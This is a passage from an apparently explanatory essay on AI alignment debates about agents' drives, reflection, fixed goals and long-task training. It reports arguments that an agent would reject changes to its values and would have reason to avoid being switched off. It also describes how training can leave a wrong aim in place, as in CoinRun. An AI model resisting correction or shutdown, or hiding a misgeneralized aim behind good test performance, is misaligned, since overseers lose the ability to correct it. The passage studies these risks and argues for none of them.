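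Turner answered that an agent strongly motivated by diamonds would judge a plan to change its values as it judges any other plan, and would reject the change if it expected the new values to lead to fewer diamonds. In Turner's view, drives disappear mainly when they conflict directly with other powerful drives, whereas many conflicts are only over resources and leave room for compromise. Suppose an agent wants both diamonds and staples, and one comet could yield 10 tonnes of diamonds or 2 tonnes of staples, while another could yield 2 tonnes of diamonds or 10 of staples. Splitting each comet evenly between the two products would give the agent 6 tonnes of each, but using the first only for diamonds and the second only for staples would give it 10 tonnes of each.

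So the drives can merge into one consistent plan without either disappearing. That is reassuring if one of them is concern for people, but less reassuring about power-seeking, because an agent with several well-coordinated aims has as much reason to avoid being switched off as an agent with one.

Turner's argument also requires the drive to be active while the agent reflects. Another commenter expected the surviving drives to be those most closely tied to planning and reflection, such as curiosity or a desire for power. The rest would be like the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which a person may treat as an obstacle to plan around. The commenter feared that many safety properties would be such urges. *Broad picture of human values* makes a similar point with a fear of spiders, which a person may not value and can remove through therapy. A third commenter suggested that reflection is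 a context like any other, so developers could reward an agent for reaching the right conclusions while it reflects. Nobody knows how far a drive learned in mazes would carry over to that context.

Others doubt that the drives would settle into a fixed goal. One reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes real learning systems as having something closer to a spread of possible goals, which depends on the situation and changes with experience. This fits what is known about people, but people can't inspect and rewrite their own brains, so they are weaker evidence about an AI system that could inspect and rewrite itself.

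Even if an AI's goal can change, people may not be able to influence it. A commenter on *wrapper-minds are the enemy* imagined an AI that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, then switches to staples. No argument about human welfare would change its goal. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought that even an AI without a fixed goal would eventually build one with a fixed goal, because that is the most efficient way to use the universe's resources. Turner doubted that AIs with fixed goals are the best at achieving goals and noted that nobody had yet observed a network with a single goal that is active in every situation.

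### Training for long tasks

An agent can come to pursue outcomes persistently without first reflecting on its values, because companies already train agents to stick to long tasks. Even a low error rate per step ruins most attempts at a task with hundreds of steps, unless the agent notices its mistakes and returns to the task. Training on long tasks therefore rewards agents that keep pursuing an outcome, whether they do so by searching or by following rules such as "if a step fails, reread the instructions and try another way".

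This is the most practical argument that heuristic networks will come to act as planners, since it doesn't depend on money pumps or self-modification. However, it gives more reason to expect persistence within a task than a fixed goal across tasks. An agent might work on a software bug for a day, then work equally hard on a tax return, with no aim connecting the two. nostalgebraist describes human abilities this way.

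Sohl-Dickstein replied differently in the discussion of the hot mess study. He argued that companies are working hard to reduce their models' total error, but put no meaningful pressure on how much of the remaining error is consistent and how much is erratic. For example, one agent might always fail the same 5 tasks out of 100, while another fails each task 5% of the time. Both have the same average score, so training that rewards success favors neither.

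Training can correct errors that lower the score, but a wrong aim may not lower it. In CoinRun, every coin was at the end of the level during training, so an agent that aimed for the end instead of the coin lost no reward. Erratic slips on a long task usually do reduce reward, so training could remove most of them and leave the wrong aim in place. The agent would then look more reliable in every test that resembled its training, and would be better at pursuing the wrong aim in situations where the intended aim required different actions.
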